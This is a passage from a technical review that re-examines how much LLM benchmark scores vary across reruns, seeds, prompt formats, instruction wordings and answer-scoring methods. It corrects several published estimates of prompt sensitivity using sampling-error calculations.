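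Accuracy differed by up to 15 points between the best and worst of ten real runs. This gap is very large, though it is the most extreme among 80 combinations of model, task and prompting style. For a test of 100 items, the smallest in the study, the spread formula gives a gap of about 15 points across ten runs if half of the marks change between any two runs.

The abstract also mentions a gap of up to 70% between two accuracy figures. Atil and colleagues computed the higher figure by counting an item as right if any of the ten runs got it right, and the lower by counting it as right only if every run did. For Mixtral on college mathematics, the two figures are 75% and 3%. The paper's discussion calls them maximum and minimum accuracy, but no run needs to have scored near either value. A model that guessed at random on 100 true/false questions would have a gap of nearly 100 points after ten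 runs, although nearly all of its real scores would lie between 40% and 60%.

Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause of the variation, since they did not control the servers. But when they ran the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations, its output was deterministic. This fits the explanation Thinking Machines Lab later gave.

Some providers do not offer a temperature of zero. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users of GPT-5 cannot set the temperature, so repeated runs are the only way to check how much its output varies. Over three runs, GPT-5's overall success rate stayed near 96%, but the number of valid test cases it wrote changed for 10 of the 43 requirements. Providers can also update a model without changing its name, so a study that runs its templates weeks apart may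 be comparing two models.

Software agents, which work through a task in many steps, have far more opportunities to diverge. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on which run they selected, the score of the same agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain under these conditions takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. A simple formula gives nearly the same numbers:

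runs needed for each condition ≈ 2 × 2.8² × s²/gap²

Here s is the run-to-run standard deviation. If s is 1.5 points, the formula gives 8.8 runs for a 2-point gap and 35 for a 1-point gap. These numbers apply to a gap on those 500 tasks. A claim about new tasks must also allow for item sampling error.

### Different seeds on small reasoning tests

Reasoning models write out long solutions before answering, and their developers usually recommend temperatures well above zero. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives a range of 0.6 to 1.0. Researchers often test such models on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, where one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

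Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models with 20 seeds each. They report a standard deviation between seeds of 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure cannot be a standard deviation and is probably a range. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and if the answers are independent, the standard deviation of the score cannot exceed 9.1 points, the value when the model has a 50% chance of solving each problem. The highest standard deviation on AIME 2024 in the paper's results table is 8.9. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.7% on that test with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, its standard deviation was 0.3 points.

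With a standard deviation of 4.8 points, two prompts run once each would have to differ by more than 13 points on AIME for the gap to be significant. With ten runs each, that threshold falls to about 4 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds. Published AIME scores for the models they surveyed were based on 1 to 64 answers per problem. When they repeated the tests, reported gains of 10 to 15 points for the OpenRS family of models were no longer statistically significant. DeepScaleR's gain remained significant, with a score of 37.0% against 28.7% for its base model. This gap is about three times its run-to-run standard error after ten runs, but would have been about equal to it with a single run of each model.

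The same calculation weakens another of the paper's findings. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran identical tests on five computing clusters and attributed the differences in AIME scores to hardware. Scores varied by up to 8 points for an OpenRS model and 6 points for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. But the DeepSeek model's scores had a standard deviation of 6.3 points between seeds, so an average over ten seeds has a standard error of about 2 points. Five such averages would spread over 4.6 points by chance, and a spread of up to 7.7 points would not be statistically significant. Different hardware can change individual answers without making any cluster better or worse overall, and the 6-point spread is compatible with that.

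Averaging over more answers reduces the noise at about the expected rate. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports scores for Qwen3-1.7B under three seeds, averaging eight answers per problem. The scores were 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% on AIME 2024, but much closer when averaged over four competitions, at 34.0%, 35.1% and 35.3%. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, averaged 32 answers per problem and still found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME. They therefore treat differences of a point or less on a 30-problem test as noise.

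Seeds also affect training, where they set a new model's random initial weights, among other things. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their seed. The models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.21 points on HellaSwag, 0.57 on MMLU and 2.15 on COPA, which has only 100 items. The paper describes this variation as generally well below the 95% confidence interval of a single model's score, but that compares one standard deviation with about two standard errors. The standard deviation between seeds is smaller than one standard error on HellaSwag (0.21 against 0.47) but larger on MMLU (0.57 against 0.37).

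A prompt study compares two wordings on one finished model, so its noise floor should not include variation between training seeds. That variation matters when someone claims that one training method is better than another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that retraining a model with another seed changed its scores more than any change to the data or method that the study tested. Training noise and evaluation noise are easy to confuse because a retrained model's score contains both. When Gkountouras and colleagues repeated their training, the scores on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Rerunning the evaluation of one such model gave a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 1.2 points for training itself, but this is a rough estimate because each measurement used only three or four runs.

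### An audit with reruns and rewordings

*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of change on the same 150 items from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Each item contains a user's request and a description of the available software functions. The model has to call the right functions with the right arguments, and a program compares the call with the accepted answers. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, through the companies that host them.

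Each model answered the original prompts ten times at temperature zero. It then answered four reworded versions five times each. One version removed extra spaces and line breaks, and another put neutral labels around the request. A third began with an instruction to use the provided tools when needed, and the fourth ended with an instruction to answer through the function-calling interface.

Rerunning the same prompt rarely changed the mark. Over ten runs, the mark changed at least once on 4 of the 150 items for Gemini, 1 for the smaller Llama model and 3 for the larger one. Chen and colleagues report that rewording the prompt caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning it, depending on the model.

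These ratios are wrong because they compare two different quantities. The figure for rewording is the standard deviation of differences on single items, while the figure for rerunning is the standard deviation of differences between total scores. A total score averages over 150 items, so its standard deviation is about √150, or 12, times smaller. The ratio would be about 12 even if rewording had no effect. An appendix table gives the standard deviations for reruns on single items, and its caption states that the two levels are not comparable. Squaring an item-level standard deviation gives almost exactly the share of marks that differ, so rewording and rerunning can be compared fairly on that share.

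| Model | Marks that differ between two identical runs | Marks that differ between two rewordings | Published ratio of standard deviations | Ratio on single items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.5% | 16 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.5% | 58 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% | 11 | 1.0 |

For the larger Llama model, rewording the prompt changed no more marks than rerunning it did. For the other two models, rewording changed a little over two more marks per hundred than rerunning. This excess is approximate because the paper reports rerun variation only for the original prompts, not for the reworded ones.

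The average accuracies lead to the same conclusion. Over the four rewordings, they ranged from 79.7% to 81.7% for Gemini, from 71.5% to 73.3% for the smaller Llama model and from 81.7% to 81.9% for the larger one. Run-to-run variation alone would produce spreads of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.7 points, so wording affected the first two models' scores on these 150 items. But even if the four rewordings were equally good over all possible requests, the spread formula would give just under 2 points for each of those two models, and Chen and colleagues observed almost exactly that. There is therefore no evidence that any of the rewordings would do better on new requests.

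Some of the changed marks may have little to do with how the models understood the requests. Malformed calls made up 30% of the smaller Llama model's failures, compared with 7% for the larger one and under 1% for Gemini. An instruction to use the function-calling interface could plausibly change how often a model makes malformed calls.

The paper's practical advice still holds after the correction. When reruns at temperature zero are this stable, extra reruns add little, and the effort is better spent on more items or more wordings. A tester still has to confirm that stability on enough items. When Chen and colleagues recalculated Gemini's noise from random selections of only 25 items, the estimates ranged from zero to 6 points.

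### What one answer per item can show

A tiny shift in probability, such as the earlier example's fall from 51% to 49%, can flip a greedy answer. If the software is fully deterministic, the flip will recur on every repeat, so repeating the greedy runs cannot show that the probabilities were close to even under both wordings.

If the tester instead samples one answer from each prompt, the two answers differ 50.02% of the time, compared with 49.98% for two answers sampled from the first prompt. Detecting a shift this small reliably would take about 9,800 runs of each prompt. Detecting a fall from 95% to 55%, which greedy decoding would miss, would take only about 15.

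Greedy decoding and sampling can give very different flip rates for a whole test. For example, a test might have many yes/no items with probabilities of "yes" spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a new wording might lower nearly all of these probabilities by 2 points. Under greedy decoding, 2% of the answers would flip, all on items where the model was close to undecided. With one sampled answer per prompt, about a third of the answers would differ between the two wordings, but about as many would differ between two runs of the same wording. Neither flip rate directly measures the typical 2-point shift in probability.

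*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how token probabilities vary between identical requests and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If an item's greedy answer changes on a repeat, two tokens were therefore probably nearly tied. But hardware rounding differences are small, so a model can return the same answer every time even when that answer has a probability of only 51%.

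For a short answer, such as a letter or "yes", a tester can read the probability directly if the provider reveals it. A reasoning model's answer depends on the solution it writes first, so the final token's probability applies only to that solution. To estimate how likely the answer is overall, the tester has to generate many solutions at the model's normal temperature and count how often each answer appears.

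## Checking reported accuracy gaps between formats and instruction wordings

Much of what researchers believe about the size of prompt sensitivity comes from two studies of models that are long out of date. Sclar and colleagues changed the layout of the prompt but kept the words, while Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the wording of the instruction. Both studies found very large effects, but neither reported the discordance rate d, which we need to calculate how large a spread chance would produce.

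When there are many templates, the average of d over all pairs has a ceiling. Ten templates disagree most about an item when five get it right and five get it wrong. Then 25 of the 45 pairs disagree, so the average cannot exceed 25/45, or 0.56. With hundreds of templates, the ceiling is almost exactly 0.5. If a reported spread is clearly larger than chance would produce with d at its ceiling, the spread is real whatever the actual value of d.

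### Ten formats on 1,000 items

Sclar and colleagues generated their formats from a small grammar. Each field in a format has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar varies the separators, the spacing between fields, the capitalization of the labels and the numbering of answer options (A and B, 1 and 2, I and II). It never replaces a label with a synonym, and when the numbering of the options changes, the instruction changes to match. The task therefore stays the same across formats, which is less certain in studies that rewrite whole instructions.

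The researchers tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using several LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with one or five worked examples in the prompt. The median accuracy spread was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, and the largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points.

Each score in the ten-format comparison is almost certainly based on 1,000 items. An appendix table on the same tasks and formats gives that figure, as does a description of the significance tests. The number is not immediately clear because the paper also describes a search procedure that does not try every format on every item. All formats had the same items and worked examples, so the comparison is paired.

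Ten equally good formats tested on 1,000 items have an expected spread of 3.1 points at d = 0.2 and 5.1 points at the ceiling. Even at the ceiling, chance would produce a spread above 7.5 points slightly less than 5% of the time. The study's median spread was 7.5 points, so about half of its spreads would be statistically significant on their own. The spreads of 15 points or more are far above what chance would produce.

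Chance still inflates the median spread of 7.5 points somewhat. Dividing 7.5 by 3.08, the range constant for ten formats, gives a standard deviation of about 2.4 points among the formats' accuracies. Subtracting the noise variance and converting back to a range reduces the spread to 6.8 points at d = 0.2 and 5.5 at the ceiling. Chance therefore probably contributed between 0.7 and 2 points.

A second set of measurements from the study leads to a similar result without relying on the best and worst formats. The researchers scored 500 formats on 250 items each, using LLaMA-2-7B with one worked example. On the median task, the measured accuracies had a standard deviation of about 4 points. Noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 2.0 points at d = 0.2 and 3.2 at d = 0.5. Removing it leaves a standard deviation of between 2.4 and 3.5 points in the formats' true accuracies, so a typical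 change of format moved this model's accuracy by a few points.

The same 250-item scores were used to estimate that going from 10 to 20 formats would widen the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. With so few items, doubling the number of formats would widen the spread by 1.3 to 2.1 points on average even if all the formats were equally good. Sampling noise therefore accounts for part of the 17%, but it is impossible to say how much.

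In the capital letters example, accuracy rose from 37.2% to 44.1%. Scores on 250 items would be multiples of 0.4%, which 44.1% is not, but both scores are possible with 1,000 items. With 1,000 items, the gap is 4.9 standard errors if d = 0.2 and 3.1 if d = 0.5. A gap of 4.9 standard errors would be too large to attribute to sampling noise. A gap of 3.1 could still be noise, because the researchers sampled 30 single changes of this kind on each of 53 tasks, or 1,590 in all, and about three of those would reach 3.1 standard errors by chance. We therefore can't tell whether this gap is noise without knowing d.

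The single changes are more convincing when taken together. Under probability ranking, 11% of them moved accuracy by at least five points. If those scores also come from 1,000 items, chance would produce shifts that large in at most 2.5% of the changes.

### When the better model depends on the format

A format that raises every model's score equally would barely affect a comparison between models. Sclar and colleagues therefore checked how often changing the format reverses a ranking. In cases where one model led another by at least two points under one format, they counted how often the other model led by at least two points under a second format. This happened 14.1% of the time for LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, and 14.0% of the time for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B.

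Many two-point reversals between equally good models would occur by chance. With 1,000 items and a discordance rate of 0.2 between the models, the standard error of their gap is 1.4 points. If the errors under the two formats were independent, the second format would reverse a two-point lead about 8% of the time, or about 19% of the time at a discordance rate of 0.5. The 14% figures alone are therefore not evidence that formats matter.

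The significance tests are much better evidence. Both leads were significant in 76% of the reversals between the two LLaMA-2 models and in 47% of those between LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B. Multiplying these shares by the 14% reversal rate gives significant reversals in about 11% and 7% of cases. The tests were one-sided at the 5% level, so if two models were equally good under every format, the second test would be significant in the opposite direction no more than 5% of the time. Where one model is truly better, significant results in both directions are even rarer.

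Some reversals between LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B are therefore real, probably including most of the significant ones. The evidence is weaker for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, at 7% against a limit of 5%, although the limit is generous because it assumes the models are equally good on all 53 tasks. The researchers did not select the most extreme pairs of formats for this analysis, so the correction for picking a best and a worst template does not apply.

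The ranking of formats also differed between models. When one format beat another with LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so with LLaMA-2-13B 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was only 61% even for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Noise lowers these figures because it can easily reverse the order of two formats with similar accuracy. But if format affected two models' accuracy in the same way, about 70% to 80% of pairs would still come out in the same order on a task with the median spread. Format therefore really did affect these models differently, and a format that works well for one model is a poor guide to what will work for another.

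### Searching 320 formats

For more expensive models, Sclar and colleagues replaced the full comparison with a search that uses Thompson sampling. The search keeps a probability distribution for each format's accuracy. In each round it draws one value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest value on another small batch of items, and updates that format's distribution. Half the evaluation budget goes to finding the best format, and the other half to finding the worst in the same way. The search therefore tests the likely best and worst formats on many items and the rest on only a few.

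With 320 formats and a budget of 40,000 answers per task, each format received 125 items on average. The median spread was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 for LLaMA-2-70B, and the largest spreads were 56 and 88 points, respectively. These results do not allow a fair comparison of the two models because GPT-3.5 was scored by exact prefix matching and LLaMA-2-70B by probability ranking.

The average of 125 items per format cannot be the right number for judging these spreads. If every format had been tested on 125 items and the researchers had reported the highest and lowest scores, chance would have produced a spread of about 16 points at d = 0.2, far more than GPT-3.5's median of 6.4. Either the best and worst formats were tested on many more items, or changing the format hardly ever changed GPT-3.5's answers. The first explanation is plausible because the search concentrates on the best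 and worst formats. In a separate test of the search, the researchers rescored the two chosen formats on all the data, but they do not mention doing so for GPT-3.5.

If the highest- and lowest-scoring formats did receive all 1,000 items, the expected spread of 320 equally good formats is 4.1 points at d = 0.1, 5.8 at d = 0.2 and 9.1 at d = 0.5. GPT-3.5's median spread of 6.4 points falls within this range, so we can't tell whether it exceeds chance without knowing d. A quarter of its tasks had spreads of at least 14.8 points, which is more than expected by chance at any of these values of d. LLaMA-2-70B's median spread is also above chance.

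With 51,200 answers, Thompson sampling came within one point of what the paper calls the true spread, which is the spread over all 320 formats on the full data for each task. The word "true" can mislead here, because this spread still contains the item sampling error of those data. The search can recover the spread on a given test set with relatively little compute, but it cannot be used to tell how much of that spread would recur on new questions.

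### Hundreds of wordings on 100 items

Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo reword the instructions for 25 tasks, and a person then removed the faulty versions. Ten tasks came from LMentry, a set of simple language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter, and had about 240 usable wordings each. The other 15 came from BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and had about 175 each. The researchers tested 16 open models on LMentry and 11 of them on BIG-bench Hard. To keep the evaluation manageable, they tested each wording on 100 randomly selected items.

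That description does not make clear whether all wordings were tested on the same 100 items. If each wording was tested on a different selection, a wording with unusually hard items would score badly with every model and look like a bad wording.

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, by Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, reused the released scores and lists 100 examples for each BIG-bench Hard task and between 26 and 100 for each LMentry task. It also equates 200 answers with 1.15% of the complete data for an average BIG-bench Hard task, which implies about 17,400 answers per model, or 174 wordings times 100 examples. If examples had been selected separately for each wording, the number of different examples per task would have been much larger than 100. Every wording was therefore almost certainly tested on the same examples, and unequal difficulty cannot explain the differences between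 wordings.

Item sampling error remains, and on 100 items it is large. The expected spread of 240 equally good wordings is 18 points at d = 0.2 and 28 at the ceiling. Some of the study's results exceed even 28 points. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B got 74% right with its best wording and 17% on average over all wordings. At an average accuracy of 17%, d can be at most about 0.28, and chance would lift the best of 240 wordings only about 10 points above the average, far less than the observed 57. The gap may not reflect the model's ability to rhyme, though, since a strict scorer can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form.

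The paper's examples of small edits with large effects are harder to judge. Falcon-7B succeeded 81% of the time when told to write a word that does not "include" a given letter, but only 19% of the time when "have" replaced "include". The accuracies listed for this task are all multiples of 1/26, so the test evidently had 26 items, one for each letter of the alphabet. With 26 items, the expected spread in accuracy across 240 equally good wordings is 35 points at d = 0.2 and 55 points at the ceiling. Many of the listed gaps are between 23 and 42 points, and the researchers chose them from a large number of pairs.

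However, the 26 letters are the whole alphabet, so if the model decoded greedily, its success rate has no item sampling error. The 62-point gap is then the exact difference in Falcon-7B's performance between those two sentences. This does not mean that "have" is a worse word than "include" in other instructions. With Flan-T5-XL, the same substitution raised accuracy from 42% to 73%.

Chance alone clearly cannot explain some of the accuracy gaps reported for OpenAI's models. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked which of two words was longer, putting quotation marks around the words raised its accuracy from 4% to 70%. Even if the two prompts disagreed on as many items as possible, that gap would be more than seven standard errors on 100 items. But guessing would get about half of these questions right, so an accuracy of 4% suggests that the scorer rejected most of the answers for their form.

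### What Kendall's W and the Friedman test can establish

Mizrahi and colleagues focused more on rankings than on spreads. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every wording and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMentry tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. They concluded that a single wording gives an unreliable ranking for many tasks.

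Noise lowers W even when wording has no effect. With many wordings, W is roughly the variance of the models' true accuracies divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. On 100 items at d = 0.2, the noise has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. W would be about 0.71 if the models' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points, and about 0.86 if it were 8 points.

The values for BIG-bench Hard are therefore compatible with all wordings being equally good, especially since the researchers found that all their models struggled on those tasks, so the models presumably had similar scores. Noise is an unlikely explanation for LMentry. It would produce such low values of W only if the true accuracies of the 16 models had a standard deviation of just 2 to 5 points, even though the models range from 80 million to 15 billion parameters.

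The paper also reports that 15 of the 25 tasks had at least one pair of wordings whose rankings mostly disagreed. This adds little evidence, because 175 wordings form 15,225 pairs and 240 form 28,680, and the most extreme of so many pairs can disagree strongly by chance.

The Friedman test addresses a different question, namely whether some wordings are consistently better than others. For each model, the analyst ranks all wordings by accuracy and then adds up each wording's ranks over the models. If wording had no effect, the sums would differ only slightly. The paper reports significant differences on 21 of the 25 tasks. (A caption describes the result as a difference between rankings of models, but a test with the roles of models and wordings exchanged would have given p-values near zero for every task, and the published values go up to 0.9.)

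About one significant result in 25 would be expected by chance, so 21 is far more than expected. All wordings were tested on the same items, so the differences can't come from some wordings getting harder items. But the Friedman test uses models, not items, as its repeated observations, so a significant result means that models tend to share a preference on these 100 items. Suppose one wording helps with long words and another with short words, and the sample happens to contain more long words. Most models would then do better with the first wording, and the test would be significant even if the two wordings were equally good over all possible items.

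The p-values are also too small, because the test assumes that the models are independent. Seven of the 16 models on LMentry were versions of T5, and six were versions of LLaMA. Models with a common origin can share a quirk, which the test then counts as evidence several times. Some of the reported p-values are below 10⁻⁵⁰, though, so a correction would hardly change the conclusion for those tasks.

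A Friedman test can also miss real effects, for example when a wording helps half of the models and harms the other half, so that its ranks average out. The four tasks without a significant result therefore don't show that models were robust to wording. The test also doesn't estimate the size of an effect. With 16 models and consistent ranks, even a difference of a point or two could be significant.

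To rule out the possibility that models had seen the automatic wordings in training, Mizrahi and colleagues added 14 tasks, each with 7 to 12 wordings that people had written later. The Friedman test was significant on seven of these tasks, whereas fewer than one would be expected by chance. The choice among human wordings therefore matters too, at least on these items, but this result is considerably weaker than the usually cited 21 out of 25.

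Another test needs a correction for selection. For four OpenAI models and ten tasks, the researchers compared the benchmark's original instruction with the best rewording they could find, chosen by score from ten finalists, and 26 of the 40 differences were significant by McNemar's test. If all ten finalists and the original were equally good, the winner would still appear significantly better than the original about 14% of the time, or in about six of the 40 comparisons. Chance could therefore explain some of the 26 results, but not most of them.

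### Thousands of variants

In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues changed several parts of the prompt at once. They combined 13 instruction wordings, six ways of labeling the options, seven separators, six orders of the options and either zero or five worked examples, for over 6,500 variants of each item. They took 100 items from each of 78 test sets and ran small open models (1 to 8 billion parameters). In the most striking result, the accuracy of a model from the OLMo family on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99%.

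If the 6,500 variants were independent, chance would produce a spread of about 24 points at d = 0.2 and 37 at the ceiling, far less than the observed range of 98 points. But some variants always put the correct answer first and others always put it last. A model that always picked the first option would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. A preference for certain positions could therefore explain nearly the whole range, so the result should not be cited as an effect of wording.

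Habba and colleagues also report that worked examples reduce sensitivity but do not remove it, since accuracy with five examples still varied by more than 20 points on every test set they show. Chance alone could produce that much variation. At d = 0.2, 240 independent variants would be expected to spread over 18 points on 100 items, and they tested over 3,000 variants with five examples. Many of those share most of their features, so they are equivalent to fewer than 3,000 independent ones, but the range alone is not enough to tell whether any sensitivity remained.

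A better measure from the same study averages over all other features of the prompt. For Mistral-7B, average accuracy differed by 8 points between instruction wordings. This effect is clearly real if the averages cover all 7,800 items, because chance would then produce a spread of less than 2 points over 13 wordings. It may be due to chance if the averages cover a single test set of 100 items.

The paper reports, under the heading of statistical significance, that Mistral's accuracy with the original prompt was more than one standard deviation above its average in 35 of 57 MMLU subjects. This is not a significance test in the usual sense. About 16% of values from a bell curve lie that far above the mean, so we would expect an ordinary prompt to do this well in about nine subjects. The excess indicates that the original prompt suited Mistral unusually well, but not by how many points, because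 the standard deviation itself contains noise.

### Spreads on larger tests

Maia Polo and colleagues tested 15 open models with 100 formats on all of MMLU, and their results show the effect of test size most clearly. When accuracy was averaged over all 57 subjects, the spreads between formats were relatively small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every format. Within single subjects, the average spread for most models was around 10 points.

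A subject has about 246 questions on average. On that many questions, the expected spread of 100 equally good formats is 7 points at d = 0.1 and 10 points at d = 0.2. On all 14,042 questions, it is only 1.3 points at d = 0.2. Item sampling error would therefore produce both the large spreads within subjects and the small spreads overall, so the 10-point figure alone is not evidence of prompt sensitivity.

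The same data allow a better test. Each subject has its own questions, so a format that is truly better should rank high in many subjects. For Gemma-7B-it, the agreement between format rankings across subjects was W = 0.45, compared with about 0.02 expected by chance. Some formats were therefore truly better for this model, and their advantage carried over to new questions. We can estimate from W that the formats' true accuracies within a subject had a standard deviation slightly smaller than that of the noise, or just under 2 points if d was 0.2. Agreement was notably lower for all other models.

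Maia Polo and colleagues also varied the instructions for a language model that grades other models' answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini 100 grading prompts and had it judge four models of similar ability. The ranking changed with 36% of the prompts. Chance alone can easily reorder models that are this close, so we can't tell whether the prompts caused the changes without knowing the size of the gaps between the models.

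Chance cannot explain some recent effects on large tests. Su and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU varied by 45.6 points across thirty separators. Even if they had used only 1,000 questions, thirty equally good separators would have a spread of at most about 6.5 points. Without the worst separator, "?", the other 29 accuracies still have a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, when noise would give at most 1.6. By contrast, when Chen and colleagues tried four rewordings on a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, its accuracy changed by no more than chance would produce. The two studies made different edits and used different tests, so they do not establish that newer models are less sensitive.

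### How many prompts a stable average needs

If accuracy depends on the prompt, a tester can report the average over many prompts. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to choose how many prompts to use. The tester runs a fairly cheap model on 100 random variants of the prompt and treats the average score as the true value. The tester then draws smaller random subsets and finds the smallest size whose average meets an error target, which the paper set at an error of at most one point with a probability of at least 90%.

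Their rule is in fact slightly stricter than the target. It requires 95% of subsets to fall within one point, so the number is approximately

prompts needed ≈ (1.96 × s)²

where s is the standard deviation of accuracy over prompts, in points. If s is 2 points, 15 prompts are enough. If s is 4 points, the number is 61. The published procedure would give only about 38 in that case, because a subset of 38 already contains more than a third of the hundred prompts that define the truth. The procedure therefore underestimates the number whenever accuracy varies a lot.

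Lior and colleagues applied the method to five leading models of early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used MMLU, GPQA-Diamond and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. All five models' scores varied with the prompt, and the number of prompts needed differed by model and test. Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many prompts as Llama-3.3-70B, so a tester can use the smaller model to plan an evaluation of the larger one.

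The differences between tests are partly due to how many items each one had, which the researchers say they did not investigate. The table below shows how many prompts the rule would require if all prompts were equally good over all possible questions. It assumes d = 0.2 for MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. For SimpleQA, where the researchers drew new questions for each prompt, it assumes an accuracy of 40% and no other source of variation.

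| Test | Items for each prompt | Standard deviation from chance | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | the same 5,700 | 0.4 points | 1 |
| SimpleQA | 1,000, drawn anew from about 4,000 | 1.3 points | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | the same 198 | 2.2 points | 20 |

Needing 20 prompts for GPQA-Diamond therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is sensitive to wording in general. GPT-4o's results also include run-to-run variation, because the researchers ran it at a temperature of 1.

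Lior and colleagues also note that the models' score distributions often overlap, and they conclude that there is often no definite winner. Overlap is weak evidence for this, because if two models gain and lose accuracy with the same prompts, one can be ahead on every prompt even though the distributions overlap. The relevant quantity is the gap between the models on each prompt, averaged over prompts. The weak agreement about formats that Sclar and colleagues found suggests that models often do not gain and lose accuracy together, but this can be checked directly when the scores for each prompt are available.

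Averaging over many prompts can also make an accuracy estimate seem more precise than it is. Twenty prompts might be enough to estimate a model's average accuracy on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond to within a point. But for new questions of the same kind, the standard error for a model with 60% accuracy could still be up to 3.5 points, and adding prompts would not reduce the part that comes from the choice of questions.

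## Checking whether the scoring method produced the swing

A scorer that misses more correct answers under one template than under another can produce a large gap in scores that recurs on every repeat. Significance tests cannot detect this error because they are calculated from the scorer's marks.

Let p be the true accuracy, m the share of right answers that the scorer misses and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

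measured accuracy = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)w

Suppose a model answers 80% of items correctly under both templates, and the scorer accepts no wrong answers but misses 2% of the right ones under template A and 30% under template B. The measured accuracies are 78.4% and 56.0%. On 100 items, that 22.4-point gap is more than four standard errors. On 10,000 items, the gap is the same and the standard error is a tenth as large.

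### How scorers miss right answers

Probability ranking, also called likelihood scoring, takes the most probable option letter as the model's answer on these tests. It suited older models that could not follow instructions. A chat model may be about to write "Sure" or "The answer is", and the scorer then compares four option letters that were all unlikely to come next.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the model's most probable answer letter with the answer it went on to write. On MMLU, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its letters. For Mistral 7B v0.2, they differed on 10.2% of questions, and the two accuracies were nearly equal.

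The prompt template can change which answer letter a model rates most probable much more than it changes the model's written answers. In a test with survey questions, one prompt included a sample layout ending in "Answer: C". With that prompt, C was the largest Llama 2 model's most probable letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt included an instruction to start with a single letter. The model's written answers to the sample-layout prompt were more evenly distributed.

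Scorers that read the written answer make other mistakes. On the same survey questions, simple string matching identified the chosen option in 55% of responses, while a classifier trained on labeled examples identified it in 99%. *ABCD* (2026) describes the usual extraction code for MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. The code first searches for "answer is" followed by a letter. If its earlier searches fail, it takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J, which can be the pronoun "I". *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a parser for mathematics answers in several languages that reads every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so a German answer of 1.000, meaning one thousand, would become 1.

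Such errors vary between models, and also with the template, because the template influences how a model phrases its answer. According to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), pattern matching put Gemma-3-27B ahead of Qwen-3-32B on MMLU, while human graders and a language model judge both put it behind. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that larger models tend to make fewer formatting errors, so a larger model could look less sensitive to prompts just because its answers are easier to parse.

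Better extraction doesn't always change the result. When *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) rescored Korean answers with an improved extractor, the new rankings had a 0.99 correlation with the old ones. The paper marks an answer wrong if it cannot be extracted, partly because following the requested format is itself a skill. This is reasonable if other software has to read the model's output, but it means that a gap between templates may reflect formatting rather than knowledge.

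A simple check is to report, for each template, the share of responses from which the scorer could extract no answer. If the scorer reads all other responses correctly, the true accuracy lies between the measured accuracy and the measured accuracy plus that share. For example, template A might score 80% with 2% unreadable, and template B 65% with 20% unreadable. The true accuracy would be between 80% and 82% under A and between 65% and 85% under B, so the 15-point gap does not establish which template is better.

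### The same templates with a model as judge

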